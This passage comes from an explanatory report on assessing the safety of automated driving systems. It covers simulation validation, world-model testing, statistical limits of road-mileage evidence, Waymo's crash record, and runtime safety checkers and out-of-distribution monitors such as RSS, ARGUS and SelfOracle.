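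Under the European Commission's 2022 rules, the manufacturer has to show what its simulator can do, how accurate it is, whether its software is correct, whether its users are competent and whether it suits the ODD. The manufacturer can validate the models of the sensors, the vehicle and the surroundings separately or together. It must find out which inputs affect the results most, estimate the uncertainty in those inputs and calculate how it affects the final result. If the result is too uncertain, the manufacturer has to add a safety margin.

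In the cut-in example, the simulated car with a delay of a tenth of a second stayed 0.3 metres clear. If simulated and real stopping positions differ by up to half a metre, that pass does not show that the real car would avoid a collision. The manufacturer could require a simulated gap of at least half a metre, in which case the run would fail. The manufacturer proposes the permitted difference between simulation and reality and has to justify it to the authority, as the Commission does not set one.

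Under the European rules, the authority must also carry out or witness a minimum set of physical tests, and approval cannot rest on simulation alone. The UN rules seem to be more flexible. An April 2026 proposal explaining the draft, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), would let assessors carry out confirmatory tests virtually if the simulator is suitable. The UN rules require test environments to meet strict credibility criteria, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026), and authorities may ask for demonstrations or further tests, as Sidley notes. After a May 2026 workshop on extending virtual testing to other vehicle rules, experts still had to agree on the uncertainties, safety margins and levels of credibility, as GlobalAutoRegs' *Introduction of Virtual Testing* reports.

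Engineers can make simulations more realistic by including real parts. Ebert and Weyrich (2019) describe a set-up in which a real camera films traffic scenes on a screen. In another, moving robots replace other vehicles, so engineers can also test the radar and lidar. A real car can also drive across empty ground while its driver sees simulated traffic. This reproduces the forces of braking and steering without anything for the car to hit.

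Fremont and colleagues (2020) measured the gap between simulation and track results in *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*. They simulated encounters between an automated car and a pedestrian, then repeated some of the safe and unsafe ones with a real car on a track. Of the cases that were unsafe in simulation, 62.5% were also unsafe on the track, and of the safe cases, 93.3% were also safe. A simulator this accurate is a good guide for choosing track tests. But if about one in 15 of the cases it predicts to be safe turns out to be unsafe, even in a small set of demanding cases, its results can't support a claim of one crash per million runs.

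Such comparisons are still needed because both simulators and cars have changed since 2020. *Experimental Correlation of Virtual and Physical Testing for Regulatory ADAS Features* (2026) compares simulated and physical tests of driver assistance systems, with the aim of eventually approving them by simulation alone. Driverless cars are a harder case because no driver can correct an error that did not appear in simulation.

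### Simulating what an end-to-end system sees

For a modular system, engineers can leave the cameras out of most simulations. They give the planner a list of objects, such as "car, 9 metres ahead, 30 km/h", and run the cut-in thousands of times with little computation. They test the detector separately on real images. An end-to-end system may have no place to insert such a list. It needs a picture from every camera at every moment, and the pictures must be consistent with each other.

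Replaying recorded images, known as open-loop testing, works only until the car does something different from the recording. If the original car kept its speed and the new software brakes, the next recorded image shows the road from a position the braking car has not reached. *ZYT-World* (2026) points out that open-loop testing also hides errors that build up. A network that steers slightly too far left in every frame may score well on a recording, because each new frame puts the car back in the middle of the lane. In closed-loop testing, the next image depends on what the car has just done, so the car would drift out of the lane.

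Conventional simulators render these images from hand-built 3D scenes, which can look artificial or, as with SMIRK, vary too little. By 2026, several developers were instead using driving world models, which are networks trained on recordings to generate the next camera images from the previous ones and the car's movement.

*X-World 1.6* (2026) describes a test that starts with real footage from just before a known failure. The driving network receives the images and plans a path, a program moves the car along it, and the world model generates the next images. Developers can check whether the failure happens again, change the network and repeat the test. They have also used this loop for training. The company's road testers noticed better driving afterwards, though this was an impression and not a measurement.

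*Xiaomi Auto World Model 2.0* (2026) reports that after training in a world model, an end-to-end network had fewer collisions, completed more scenarios and kept a longer time to collision in 1,000 simulated scenes. The scenes were new to the network, but like the training, the tests took place in closed-loop simulation. If the world model makes braking distances too short, a network can learn to brake too late and still pass the test, because braking distances are too short there as well. Only comparison with real driving would reveal this error.

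Delays in the simulator's response can also change a test result. ZYT-World generates one frame at a time for seven cameras, whereas, according to ZYT-World's developers, an earlier version of X-World generated frames in groups. If a group covers four frames at ten frames per second, the surroundings may not respond to the car's braking for up to 0.4 seconds. In the cut-in example, a delay of 0.2 seconds made the difference between a pass and a collision. ZYT-World takes changes in the car's position as input, so another program must convert steering and braking commands into movement. An error in that program affects the test as much as an error in the images.

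World models also have to stay accurate when their own output becomes their input. In *HorizonDrive* (2026), a planner and a world model run together on generated images, so the errors of both can accumulate. The paper reports that roads, lanes and other vehicles stayed coherent over long runs, and supports this with example images. Coherent images are necessary, but they can still show unrealistic behaviour, such as a cyclist braking in a way no real cyclist would.

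The world model and the driving network may also share weaknesses, especially if a company trains both on recordings from the same fleet. If those recordings contain few people in work clothes, for example, the generated test images may rarely show them either. Using scenarios from outside the fleet, such as crash records or another manufacturer's near misses, partly addresses this problem.

### Finding the cause of a failure

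When a car with an end-to-end system fails a test in which another car cuts in front of it, engineers may know only that it braked late. Even if the model outputs a list of detected objects that includes the other car, they can't be sure that it used that entry to plan the path.

To find out why a network braked, engineers can rerun the scene with the other car removed, repainted in a different colour or moved half a metre. If the braking stays exactly the same when the car is gone, the network was responding to something else, perhaps the brake lights of a lorry further ahead. This test works only if everything else in the scene stays the same, so a world model that generates images partly at random must be able to repeat a run exactly. The European Commission already requires this of any simulator with random elements.

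In October 2026, Japan asked the UN experts to consider whether end-to-end systems need their own rules. According to GlobalAutoRegs' summary of its paper, Japan sees advantages in these systems' flexibility and lower dependence on detailed maps, but is concerned that their decisions are hard to inspect and reproduce, and that investigators may be unable to find the cause of an accident. Japan proposed identifying the problems and discussing possible requirements before amending the rules.

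## How much road driving proves, and what a new version does to the proof

Driving on public roads tests the real car among real people, so the results don't depend on a model of the camera or the traffic. But the worst outcomes are rare. In the United States about one person dies for every 91 million miles driven, so a small test fleet can go for years without a death and still be more dangerous than human drivers.

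### What a clean record shows

Suppose a fleet drives *n* miles without a death, and its true death rate *r* per mile stays constant. The chance of such a clean record is

(1 − *r*)ⁿ ≈ e^(−*rn*)

This chance drops to 5% when *rn* is about 3 (2.996, the natural logarithm of 20). If the true rate were above 3/*n*, the fleet would have had less than a 5% chance of a clean record. Statisticians therefore call 3/*n* the 95% upper limit on the rate.

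Kalra and Paddock applied this to automated cars in *Driving to Safety* (2016), a report for the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation. Their benchmark was the 2013 US rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. A fleet has to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its rate is no higher. That would take a hundred cars 12.5 years, driving day and night at 25 miles per hour.

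The benchmark has changed little since. NHTSA estimates 1.10 deaths per 100 million miles for 2025, which puts the distance needed for proof at 272 million miles. Potter's *US Road Deaths Drop To One Of Their Lowest Levels In History* reports the agency's estimate of 1.02 for the first half of 2026, which raises the distance to 294 million. The fall may not last, because the rate for the first half of 2025 was also lower than the full-year rate, at 1.05. But if people do drive more safely, it will take more miles to prove that automated cars are as safe.

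Any large fleet will eventually have a fatal crash, and proving its safety then takes many more miles. Kalra and Paddock calculate that estimating a fleet's death rate to within 20% takes about 96 deaths, or 8.8 billion miles at the human rate. A fleet that is 20% safer than human drivers needs about 11 billion miles to have an 80% chance of showing that it is safer at all, and one that is 5% safer needs 215 billion.

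Injury rates are much easier to judge because injuries are more common than deaths. American drivers had 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles in 2013, about 71 times the number of deaths, so the distances needed are about 71 times shorter. Driving 3.9 million miles without an injury is enough to show that a system matches the human injury rate, and 161 million miles can show a 20% improvement.

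Injury rates are an imperfect substitute for death rates, though. Among human drivers there are about 70 reported injuries for each death, but the ratio may differ for software. A system that avoids most low-speed collisions but sometimes fails to see a stationary lorry at high speed could lower the injury rate while raising the death rate.

Derek Jones, who writes on evidence-based software engineering, objected in a 2025 mailing-list debate that RAND's fleet of 100 cars was far too small. He calculated that 100,000 cars driving an hour a day, 250 days a year, would cover 8.8 billion miles in 14 years. Strigini (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, replied that Kalra and Paddock were asking what a developer can prove before an authority allows mass operation. He compared this with aviation, where most large airliners have had few accidents, but a regulator certifying a new type has to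 judge whether it will be one of the exceptions.

### What a new version has shown by itself

The rate *r* applies to one version of the software in one set of conditions. If a developer replaces a version after 5 million miles without a death, that version's own record shows only that its death rate is below 3 per 5 million miles, or 60 per 100 million miles. That limit is about 55 times Kalra and Paddock's benchmark. The version may be far safer, but its own 5 million miles are too few to show it.

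In early 2026, driverless taxis run by the American company Waymo were covering more than 4 million miles a week. The table gives the time a fleet of that size would have to drive one unchanged version with a clean record to show that it matches human drivers. The rate for deaths is Kalra and Paddock's national figure. The other two rates are for the cities where Waymo operates and come from *Safety Impact*, the company's regularly updated page of crash statistics.

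| Outcome | Human rate per 100 million miles | Clean miles needed | Time at 4 million miles a week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death | 1.09 | 275 million | 69 weeks |
| Crash with serious injury or death | 21 | 14 million | 3.6 weeks |
| Crash with any injury | 377 | 0.8 million | 1.4 days |

A version can have some injury crashes and still be shown to have a lower injury-crash rate than human drivers. At Waymo's average rate, it would have three or four in 5 million miles. With three, the 95% upper limit on its rate is 1.55 per million miles, less than half the human rate of 3.77. A developer who releases new software every few weeks can therefore check each version against human drivers on injuries, but not on deaths.

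Self-learning cars would lose even the evidence on injuries. If each car updates itself daily after 300 kilometres, as in the earlier example, a day without a death shows only that that day's version kills fewer than one person every 100 kilometres.

### When earlier miles may count

These calculations use only the miles driven, but developers also have test results, proofs and the record of earlier versions. Bayesian methods can combine this knowledge with road evidence. Assessors begin with a prior, which is their judgement of how likely each possible death rate is before the road tests, and update it as the miles accumulate. However, they have to specify the whole prior and may make it too optimistic without noticing.

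*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) reduces this risk with conservative Bayesian inference. An assessor states only the beliefs she can defend, and the method fills in the rest with the assumptions least favourable to the car.

In their main example, the developers aim for a car 100 times safer than human drivers, and the assessor is 90% confident that they have succeeded. She says nothing about the other 10%, so the method assumes the case that is hardest to detect, a car only just worse than the human benchmark. Before any driving, the odds in favour of the good car are 9 to 1. After *n* miles without a death they are about

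9 × e^((*p* − ε)*n*)

where *p* is the human death rate and ε the developers' target. Being 95% confident means odds of 19 to 1, which takes 69 million miles, a quarter of Kalra and Paddock's figure. If the assessor starts with only 10% confidence, the odds start at 1 to 9 and the fleet needs 476 million miles.

The result therefore depends heavily on whether she can justify her 90% confidence. Zhao and colleagues suggest that this confidence could come from a simple, conventionally verified safety subsystem that can stop the car. Without one, it would be hard to defend 90% confidence that an end-to-end network is a hundred times safer than people.

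The team also asked how many miles a new version needs if the old one has driven 69 million without a death. It needs none if the assessor is certain that it is no worse than the old one, 19 million if she is 99% confident, and 170 million if she is 80% confident.

170 million miles is more than the old version needed when it started from nothing. The assessor had 90% confidence that the old version met a very strict target, but she has only 80% confidence that the new one is no worse than its predecessor. More surprisingly, further clean miles by the old version eventually make the new one look worse. Aghazadeh Chakherlou, Salako and Strigini (2022) explain why in *Arguing safety of an improved autonomous vehicle from safe operation*. An 80% belief that the new version is no worse allows for the possibility that the old one is excellent and the new one isn't. The longer the old version's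 clean record, the more weight this possibility gets.

The effect disappears if the assessor can defend a stronger claim, called unconditional improvement. The claim is that, however safe the old version was, the new one is no worse, with the stated probability. This could hold if the only change is an added independent monitor that can stop the car, because any dangerous failure of the new version would then also have been a failure of the old one. Under this assumption the old miles always help, but they cannot raise the assessor's confidence in the new version above her confidence in the improvement. If she is 90% confident in the improvement, the new version would have to drive about 69 million clean miles itself to reach 95%, with the same target and benchmark as before.

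Retraining a network rarely fits this description, because it can make the network worse at one task while improving it at another. Even adding a safeguard can do harm. SMIRK's safety cage, for example, rejected real pedestrians. A developer who wants to count miles driven by the earlier version therefore needs evidence about the specific change, such as tests showing that the new version still handles everything the old one did.

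Other industries also base safety arguments on improvement over an earlier system. French railway law, for instance, requires a changed system to be at least as safe as before. *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced* (Littlewood, Salako and colleagues, 2020) shows that it is too optimistic to assess a new system by starting from what engineers believed about the old one, even if the new system is certainly better.

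An invented example shows why. Suppose the old version had a 10% chance of containing a fault that would cause 100 deaths per 100 million miles, and was otherwise perfect. An update reduces the deaths this fault would cause, if it exists, to two per 100 million miles. The new version then drives 10 million miles without a death. The original fault would have caused ten deaths on average over that distance, so an assessor who still uses the estimates for the old version practically rules the fault out and expects 0.0005 deaths per 100 million miles. But the milder fault would have caused only 0.2 deaths on average, so the clean record is weak evidence against it. The assessor should expect 0.17 deaths per 100 million miles, more than 300 times as many.

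Records also need enough detail. A log may count a monitor's mistakes without recording whether the monitor braked for no reason or failed to brake. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) found that such data can lead to dangerously optimistic conclusions even when assessors try to use them cautiously. The paper also describes a method by Bishop and colleagues for releasing a system in stages. The fleet starts small and grows as its clean record supports longer forecasts of safe driving, which limits the harm if the initial confidence was misplaced.

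### What Waymo's fleet has recorded

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in and around Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Waymo compares their crashes with police-reported crashes of human-driven passenger vehicles in the same areas. It leaves freeways out of the benchmark and gives more weight to the districts where its cars drive most. It counts all crashes, regardless of who was at fault.

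| Outcome | Waymo crashes | Expected from human drivers | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% | 85–99% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% | 77–85% |
| Any injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% | 79–85% |

The crash numbers follow from Waymo's published reductions. The intervals are calculated here from Waymo's counts alone and treat the human benchmark as exact, so the real uncertainty is somewhat larger.

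The improvement varies with the type of crash. Waymo's cars were in 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, where the benchmark predicts 404, and in seven with pedestrians, where it predicts 93. The improvement was smallest in front-to-rear crashes, with 88 against a predicted 169. These make up almost half of Waymo's injury crashes, though the totals don't show who ran into whom.

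Results for single cities can be misleading. Waymo reports a 100% reduction in serious crashes in Atlanta, but its cars had driven only 8.6 million miles there. The 3/*n* limit is 0.35 serious crashes per million miles, above the human rate of 0.22, so the clean record doesn't yet show that the cars are safer than human drivers in Atlanta.

Deaths are still too rare to compare Waymo with human drivers. At the national rate for 2025, human drivers would cause about three deaths in 271.3 million miles. Waymo acknowledges that it hasn't driven enough miles for a statistically significant result, and it counts fatal crashes among serious ones. It also cites simulations of reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona. Its system avoided all of the crashes when it replaced the driver who had started them, and 82% when it replaced the other driver.

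Earlier studies found similar reductions. A peer-reviewed study by Kusano and colleagues, who work with Waymo, covered 7.1 million miles. It found 80% fewer injury crashes and 55% fewer police-reported crashes, according to *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026). A second study, covering 56.7 million miles, found 85% fewer crashes with suspected serious injuries, according to eWeek's *Waymo's Safety Stats Are So Good*, and Waymo reports 96% fewer injury crashes at intersections.

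Insurance claims provide a check that doesn't rely on police reports. The insurer Swiss Re, working with Waymo, examined claims over 25.3 million miles. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) reports that the study found 88% fewer claims for property damage and 92% fewer for bodily injury.

*Where ADS Crashes Differ* covers every operator that files federal crash reports. It compares crash types without using mileage, so it can't show whether any fleet crashes less often than people do. But if intersection crashes fall more than other crashes, they should make up a smaller share of the total, and the paper finds that its results agree with Kusano's on this. In Waymo's latest figures, intersections account for 39% of the injury crashes expected from human drivers and 8% of those Waymo's cars had.

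Waymo's record is not evidence about other companies' cars, which use different software. David Zuby, chief research officer of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, welcomed Waymo's publication of detailed crash and mileage data and hoped other companies would do the same.

### How well the comparison holds up

**The benchmark includes drunk and distracted drivers.** A car that beats the average may still drive worse than a sober, attentive person. Waymo replies that it is measuring its effect on the roads as they are, and that nobody knows how many miles sober people drive. A rough calculation suggests that alcohol doesn't explain Waymo's result. Kalra and Paddock put alcohol's share of fatal crashes at 41%. If its share of serious crashes were the same, removing those crashes from the benchmark would lower the expected number from 58 to 34, and Waymo's three would still be 91% fewer.

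Human drivers in newer cars are another demanding benchmark. Swiss Re found that Waymo had 86% fewer property claims and 90% fewer injury claims than these drivers. Waymo says no public data allow a comparison with taxi or ride-hailing drivers across a wide range of outcomes. But Chen and Shladover compared driverless cars with Uber drivers in San Francisco in 2024, so at least a local comparison is possible.

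**People don't report every crash.** Automated fleets have to report even minor contact, and 41% of Waymo's reported collisions, not counting those with pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists, changed a vehicle's speed by less than one mile per hour. Comparing all crashes would be unfair to Waymo. For injuries, Waymo raises the human benchmark, assuming that 32% of injury crashes go unreported to police. This correction is uncertain and favours Waymo. Without it, the benchmark would fall from 1,024 injury crashes to about 696, and Waymo's reduction from 82% to 74%. Waymo also claims that at least 841 people avoided injury, but the same calculation without the correction gives 513. The figures for serious crashes and airbags contain no such correction, which probably makes Waymo look slightly worse than it should.

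**The cars may have easier roads.** Quartz (2026) reports analysts' objection that the cars drive only on urban roads mapped in advance. Waymo's benchmark partly accounts for this by covering the same districts and kinds of street. Location matters because human drivers have almost four times as many serious crashes per mile in San Francisco as in Phoenix. But the benchmark doesn't adjust for the time of day. None of the five cities gets much snow, and the results can't show how the cars would do on freeways or in a northern winter.

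Waymo's cars have no driver and sometimes no passengers, so fewer people can be hurt in a crash. Waymo replies that its airbags deploy whether or not anyone is on board, and that crashes with airbag deployment fell by as much as injury crashes did.

**People help the cars remotely.** When a situation is confusing, a car can request information from a remote worker. Waymo says that an independent audit found this arrangement in line with good industry practice. But the crash record covers the software and the remote workers together, so it doesn't show how the software would perform alone. This hardly matters to passengers, but a company using the same software with less remote help couldn't rely on the record.

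**The total combines many versions.** A good average could hide a recent version that is worse. Waymo replies that safety researchers commonly pool versions, that recent miles dominate the total because the fleet has grown, and that it assesses each version separately before release. About 37% of the miles come from the first half of 2026. Waymo reported a 92% reduction in serious crashes at about 170 million miles, which implies three had occurred by then. The fleet therefore seems to have driven the next 100 million miles without another, although some police reports may still be missing. That would put the upper limit for those six months at 0.03 serious crashes per million miles, compared with 0.21 for human drivers. This is good evidence about the versions in use then, but not about one released in July.

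None of these objections seems large enough to reverse the main result. For Waymo's cars to be no safer than people, the benchmark would have to be about five times too high for injuries and more than six times too high for serious crashes. The record is strong evidence that these cars, in these cities, injure far fewer people than human drivers do. They probably also kill fewer, but that is not yet proved.

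### How safe is safe enough

Even a precise crash rate doesn't settle whether a car should be on the road. The Ethics Commission's standard is a positive balance of risks compared with human driving, which crash statistics can test directly, but only after the cars have driven a long way. *How Safe Is Really “Safe Enough” for Autonomous Vehicles?* notes that a fleet may need years to establish a positive balance for fatal crashes, and that a single software update could then undo it.

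Koopman and Widen, an engineer and a legal scholar, argue that being safer than a human driver isn't enough. A system that saved many passengers but killed a few more pedestrians could reduce total deaths while shifting risk onto pedestrians. Waymo's figures show no such shift between the broad groups they cover, since injury crashes fell for pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists. But the figures would not reveal a danger to a smaller group, such as road workers. Koopman and Widen also argue that a good average doesn't excuse negligent driving. A car that occasionally ran a red light for no reason could still be safer on average than a human driver.

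Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 takes a careful and competent human driver as its standard. This excludes drunk and reckless drivers from the comparison and fits how courts judge people by what they should have done in a given situation. The standard is harder to test with crash rates because nobody records the miles that careful drivers cover, so developers have to ask what such a driver would have done in each situation. Waymo compares how well its system avoids collisions with how well a modelled driver does, one who is unimpaired and has their eyes on the danger.

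Waymo's criterion for release is the absence of unreasonable risk. According to a summary from the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, the company looks for hazards in the vehicle's design, its driving behaviour and the running of the fleet, and sets acceptance criteria that each new version must meet. The company later uses crash statistics to check whether that process works. This order is sensible because road data always arrive too late for the version awaiting release, but outsiders have to trust the company's assessment until road data for that version are available.

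People go on dying in ordinary cars while developers collect the proof that a strict standard requires. Waymo cites another RAND study, which found that introducing automated cars when they are only slightly safer than human drivers could prevent more harm than waiting for much better ones. Strigini agrees that the argument deserves discussion, but points out that early introduction transfers risk between present and future road users. Those who share the road with the early versions bear the risk, while much of the benefit goes to people who travel years later.

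## Limiting and monitoring learned behaviour while the vehicle drives

Tests before release don't cover most situations, and data from road driving arrives too late to judge a new version. Engineers therefore also limit what a learned system can do while it drives. A runtime monitor is a separate system that checks the driving system during use and can limit or override it. Some monitors check the planned path against simple physical limits, such as braking distances. Others estimate whether the network is in a situation it can't handle.

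### A simple checker for a complex planner

In the basic design, a trained planner (the "doer") proposes a path many times a second, and a much simpler checker tests each proposal against fixed rules. If the path passes, the car follows it. If it fails, the checker either corrects it, for instance by lowering the speed, or switches to a simple fallback controller that engineers have verified by conventional means. Control engineers devised this design, called a Simplex architecture, in the 1990s so they could install new control software in a running system without having to trust it.

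A checker and a fallback are attractive for learned systems because the safety argument can rest on them, so the developer can retrain the planner without redoing the argument. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) estimates that showing a rate of one fatal accident per billion hours by driving alone would take about 30 billion miles for every new version. Researchers also propose checkers for models that are still learning, so that the safety argument doesn't have to be redone each time the model changes.

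In *ARGUS*, Wang, Lu and colleagues (2025) built such a checker for three end-to-end research systems and tested it in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator. In every frame, the monitor projects three seconds ahead, using the car's planned path and the current movement of nearby road users. It represents each road user as a box and enlarges the boxes over time to allow for errors, up to twice the original size for other vehicles. If two boxes overlap, it predicts a collision. It ignores the overlap if the predicted moment of impact has moved later since the previous frame, because the planner is probably already reacting.

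The monitor tracks recent frames and hands control to the fallback when enough of them contain a hazard, so a single bad frame does not trigger a takeover. The fallback looks for a way around obstacles and sets its speed with a standard formula for following other vehicles. The planner gets control back only after an unbroken run of frames without a hazard, which stops control from switching rapidly between the two.

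### What the safety argument then depends on

Engineers must be able to verify the checker and the fallback, so neither can be as complex as the planner. Every command has to pass through the checker, which has to act while the fallback can still prevent a crash. At 25 metres per second (90 km/h), a correct warning about a stationary lorry 30 metres ahead comes too late, because the car needs 39 metres to stop even when braking hard, at 8 metres per second squared. The checker also needs accurate information about the surroundings, because a rule about safe gaps doesn't protect someone the sensors have missed.

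Wang and colleagues state this last condition openly. Their guarantee that the monitor detects every hazard of the defined kinds holds only "given accurate perception and dynamics". To measure the effect of perception, they ran the checker once with the output of a camera-based network and once with the simulator's exact data. On 220 hazard-filled routes, the end-to-end system UniAD had 10.7 collisions per kilometre by itself, 4.9 with the checker using camera-based perception, and 3.9 with the checker using exact data.

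Perfect perception removed only about one in five of the remaining collisions, though it eliminated violations of red lights and stop signs. The other collisions must have other causes, perhaps forecasts that assume everyone will keep moving as before, or takeovers that came too late. Overall, the checker prevented 64% of violations. A real car might do worse, since the fallback's settings include a braking rate of 20 metres per second squared, about twice what an ordinary car can achieve on a dry road.

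The planner and the checker can also fail together. Suppose the planner makes a dangerous error once in 10,000 hours and the checker misses one error in 1,000. If the two fail independently, a dangerous error gets through once in 10 million hours. But if 1% of the planner's errors have a cause that also makes the checker miss them, such as a person in work clothes whom neither recognises, dangerous errors get through about once in 900,000 hours, 11 times as often. Making the checker better at catching the other errors hardly helps, because even if it caught them all, a dangerous error would still get through once in a million hours.

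Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want at least two independent subsystems, using different kinds of sensor, to be able to detect every object. They argue that about 100,000 hours of recorded driving would then be enough to support their target of one death per billion hours. This argument holds only to the extent that the subsystems fail independently, and heavy rain can degrade a camera and a lidar at the same time.

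### From time to collision to a safe gap

The simplest rule for a checker is to brake when the time to collision, the gap divided by the closing speed, falls below a threshold. Suppose the threshold is 2 seconds, and the car takes half a second to respond and then brakes at 8 metres per second squared. If the car approaches a lorry that is 10 metres per second slower, the rule triggers braking at a gap of 20 metres, and the car needs only 11 metres to avoid a collision. If it approaches a stationary lorry at 25 metres per second, the rule triggers braking at 50 metres, but the car needs 52 metres to stop, so it hits the lorry at about 18 km/h.

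A threshold that is generous in one situation can be too short in another, and time to collision gives no warning when one car follows another closely at the same speed.

Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), which Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues developed at the driver-assistance company Mobileye, assumes that the vehicle ahead may brake hard at any moment. It aims to ensure that the car never causes a crash. No rule can keep a car out of every crash, because a car surrounded by traffic on a motorway can't escape another vehicle that swerves into it. RSS expresses five everyday driving rules mathematically. A driver should not hit anyone from behind, cut in recklessly or insist on the right of way, should take care where visibility is poor, and should avoid any crash that can be avoided without causing another.

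For a car following another in the same lane, the minimum safe gap is

*d* = *v*₁ρ + *a*ρ²/2 + (*v*₁ + *a*ρ)² / (2*b*) − *v*₂² / (2*B*)

or zero if the result is negative. Here *v*₁ is the speed of the following car and *v*₂ that of the leader. The response time is ρ, and *a* is the most the follower might accelerate during it. The follower guarantees to brake at *b* or harder, and the rule assumes that the leader brakes at no more than *B*.

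The first two terms give the distance the follower covers before it starts to brake, assuming the worst case, in which it is speeding up. The third is its braking distance from the speed it has reached by then. The last is the leader's braking distance, which is subtracted because the leader also moves forward while stopping.

Suppose both cars travel at 25 metres per second, the response time is 0.5 seconds, and *a*, *b* and *B* are 2, 4 and 8 metres per second squared:

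1. During the response time, the follower covers 12.5 + 0.25 = 12.75 metres and reaches 26 metres per second.
2. It then needs 26² / 8 = 84.5 metres to stop.
3. The leader stops in 25² / 16 = 39.1 metres.
4. The minimum gap is 12.75 + 84.5 − 39.1 = 58.2 metres, or 2.3 seconds of driving.

If the gap becomes too short, the follower must brake at *b* or harder once the response time is over, until the gap is safe again or the follower has stopped. The proof starts when the gap shrinks to exactly *d*. By the definition of *d*, the follower can still stop behind the leader even in the worst case, so it will not collide with the leader before the gap is safe again or it has stopped. The same reasoning applies each time the gap becomes too short during the journey.

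The result depends heavily on the assumptions. This table changes one of them at a time:

| Assumption | Minimum gap |
|---|---|
| As in the example | 58 m |
| Response time of 1 s | 78 m |
| Follower brakes at 3 m/s² or more | 86 m |
| Follower brakes at 6 m/s² or more | 30 m |
| Follower brakes at 8 m/s² or more | 16 m |
| Leader brakes at up to 10 m/s² | 66 m |
| Leader stops dead | 97 m |

With gaps of 58 metres and cars 5 metres long, a lane carries about 1,400 cars an hour. A busy motorway lane carries around 2,000, so other drivers would keep moving into the gap in front of a car that followed this rule. If cars left enough room for the car in front to stop instantly, the lane would carry fewer than 900 an hour. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues acknowledge this trade-off between safety and traffic flow, and want regulators to set the rule's values, including separate ones for rain, ice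 and snow.

### Objections to the rule

The guarantee fails if the leader brakes harder than *B*, for example if it hits a wreck and stops almost instantly. A follower driving 58 metres behind and braking at only 4 metres per second squared would hit it at about 64 km/h. If the follower braked at 8 metres per second squared, it would stop in 55 metres, just short of the wreck. The fifth everyday rule requires this harder braking, since *b* is only the minimum.

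*Algorithmic Ethics* (2021) objected on more theoretical grounds that RSS describes motion with equations but does not state its rules in formal logic, so nobody can derive what they imply together. The paper expressed the rules in a logic of obligations and permissions. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) later described RSS in a form that a theorem prover could check, and proved that a car obeying its rules for motion in the direction of travel avoids collisions. The proof also applies to program code derived from the model. This largely answers the doubt about rigour for following distances, but not for swerving or junctions.

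Measurement errors are harder to dismiss. If the sensors measure the speed of the vehicle ahead as 25 metres per second when it is really 22, the car calculates a safe gap of 58 metres when it needs 67. *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (2022), an introduction to the model's logical foundations, cites a variant that allows for uncertain perception. Allowing for errors requires a longer gap, though, and no margin is enough if the sensors miss a vehicle altogether.

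### Detecting that a network is out of its depth

Rules such as RSS check the plan. Other monitors look for signs that the network's output is unreliable, for example because the input is unlike anything in the training data.

Stocco and Calzana (2019), in *Misbehaviour Prediction for Autonomous Driving Systems*, described SelfOracle, an early monitor of this kind. It uses an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a short code and rebuilds the image from it. The researchers trained the network on ordinary driving, so it rebuilds familiar scenes well and unfamiliar ones badly. SelfOracle measures the average squared difference between the original and rebuilt pixels, smooths this error over several frames, and raises an alarm when it exceeds a threshold. To set the threshold, the researchers fitted a statistical distribution to the errors from normal driving and chose the value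 that the error should exceed for only 5%, or 1%, of normal images.

SelfOracle was tested in a simulator on three steering networks, in darkness, rain, snow and fog that were absent from their training. At the 5% setting, the version that caught the most failures predicted 77% of 526 crashes and departures from the road, and raised false alarms in 12% of the harmless stretches in these conditions. At the 1% setting it caught 56%, with false alarms in 5%. Some warnings came six seconds ahead, but Stocco and Calzana caution that early prediction may have been easier because the weather in the tests worsened gradually.

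An unfamiliar scene is not necessarily dangerous. An autoencoder may flag a bus in an odd colour but miss a child stepping out between parked cars if the scene resembles its training data. Work on such monitors has nevertheless continued. Klöss, Bohara and colleagues (2025) report in *MANNHEIM* that a publicly funded German project developed methods for detecting unfamiliar inputs and unsafe behaviour in neural networks while they are in use.

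Developers can estimate uncertainty from the driving network's outputs instead of from the image. One method runs the same image through the network several times, each time with a few units switched off at random, and measures how much the outputs vary. Another compares the outputs of several separately trained networks. If five networks all steer within one degree of each other, the situation probably resembles their training data. If they range from 10 degrees left to 10 degrees right, at least some of them are wrong, unless they are steering around different sides of an obstacle that the car could pass either way. The networks can also agree and still be wrong, for example if they all miss a road worker because their training data contained no people in work clothes.

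According to *Predicting Safety Misbehaviours in Autonomous Driving Systems using Uncertainty Quantification* (2024), the main criticism of SelfOracle is that it has no information about the inner workings of the driving network. Some newer monitors use this information. For instance, *Collision Risk Estimation via Loss Prediction in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025) adds such a monitor to end-to-end planners because they output a path without estimating its risk.

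Advani, Hogale and Kumar (2026), in *Auditing Latent-Space Monitors for Autonomous Driving*, tested whether reading a network's internal signals helps a monitor predict failures. They trained monitors to predict when VAD, an end-to-end research system, would plan a path more than 2 metres, on average, from the one the recorded car took. They scored each monitor by the chance that it rates a random failure as riskier than a random success, so guessing scores 0.5. A monitor that read VAD's internal planning signals scored 0.868. One that used only the car's own motion, the navigation command and the planned path scored 0.924, and adding the internal signals did not clearly improve that score.

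This result could have been circular, because the planned path is also part of the definition of failure. Advani and colleagues repeated the test with other failures, such as getting too close to another road user, and again found no clear benefit from the internal signals. For the signals they tried, the criticism of SelfOracle seems less serious than it did at first. The result also suggests that outside assessors could build a useful monitor without access to a company's network.

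### How well the monitors work

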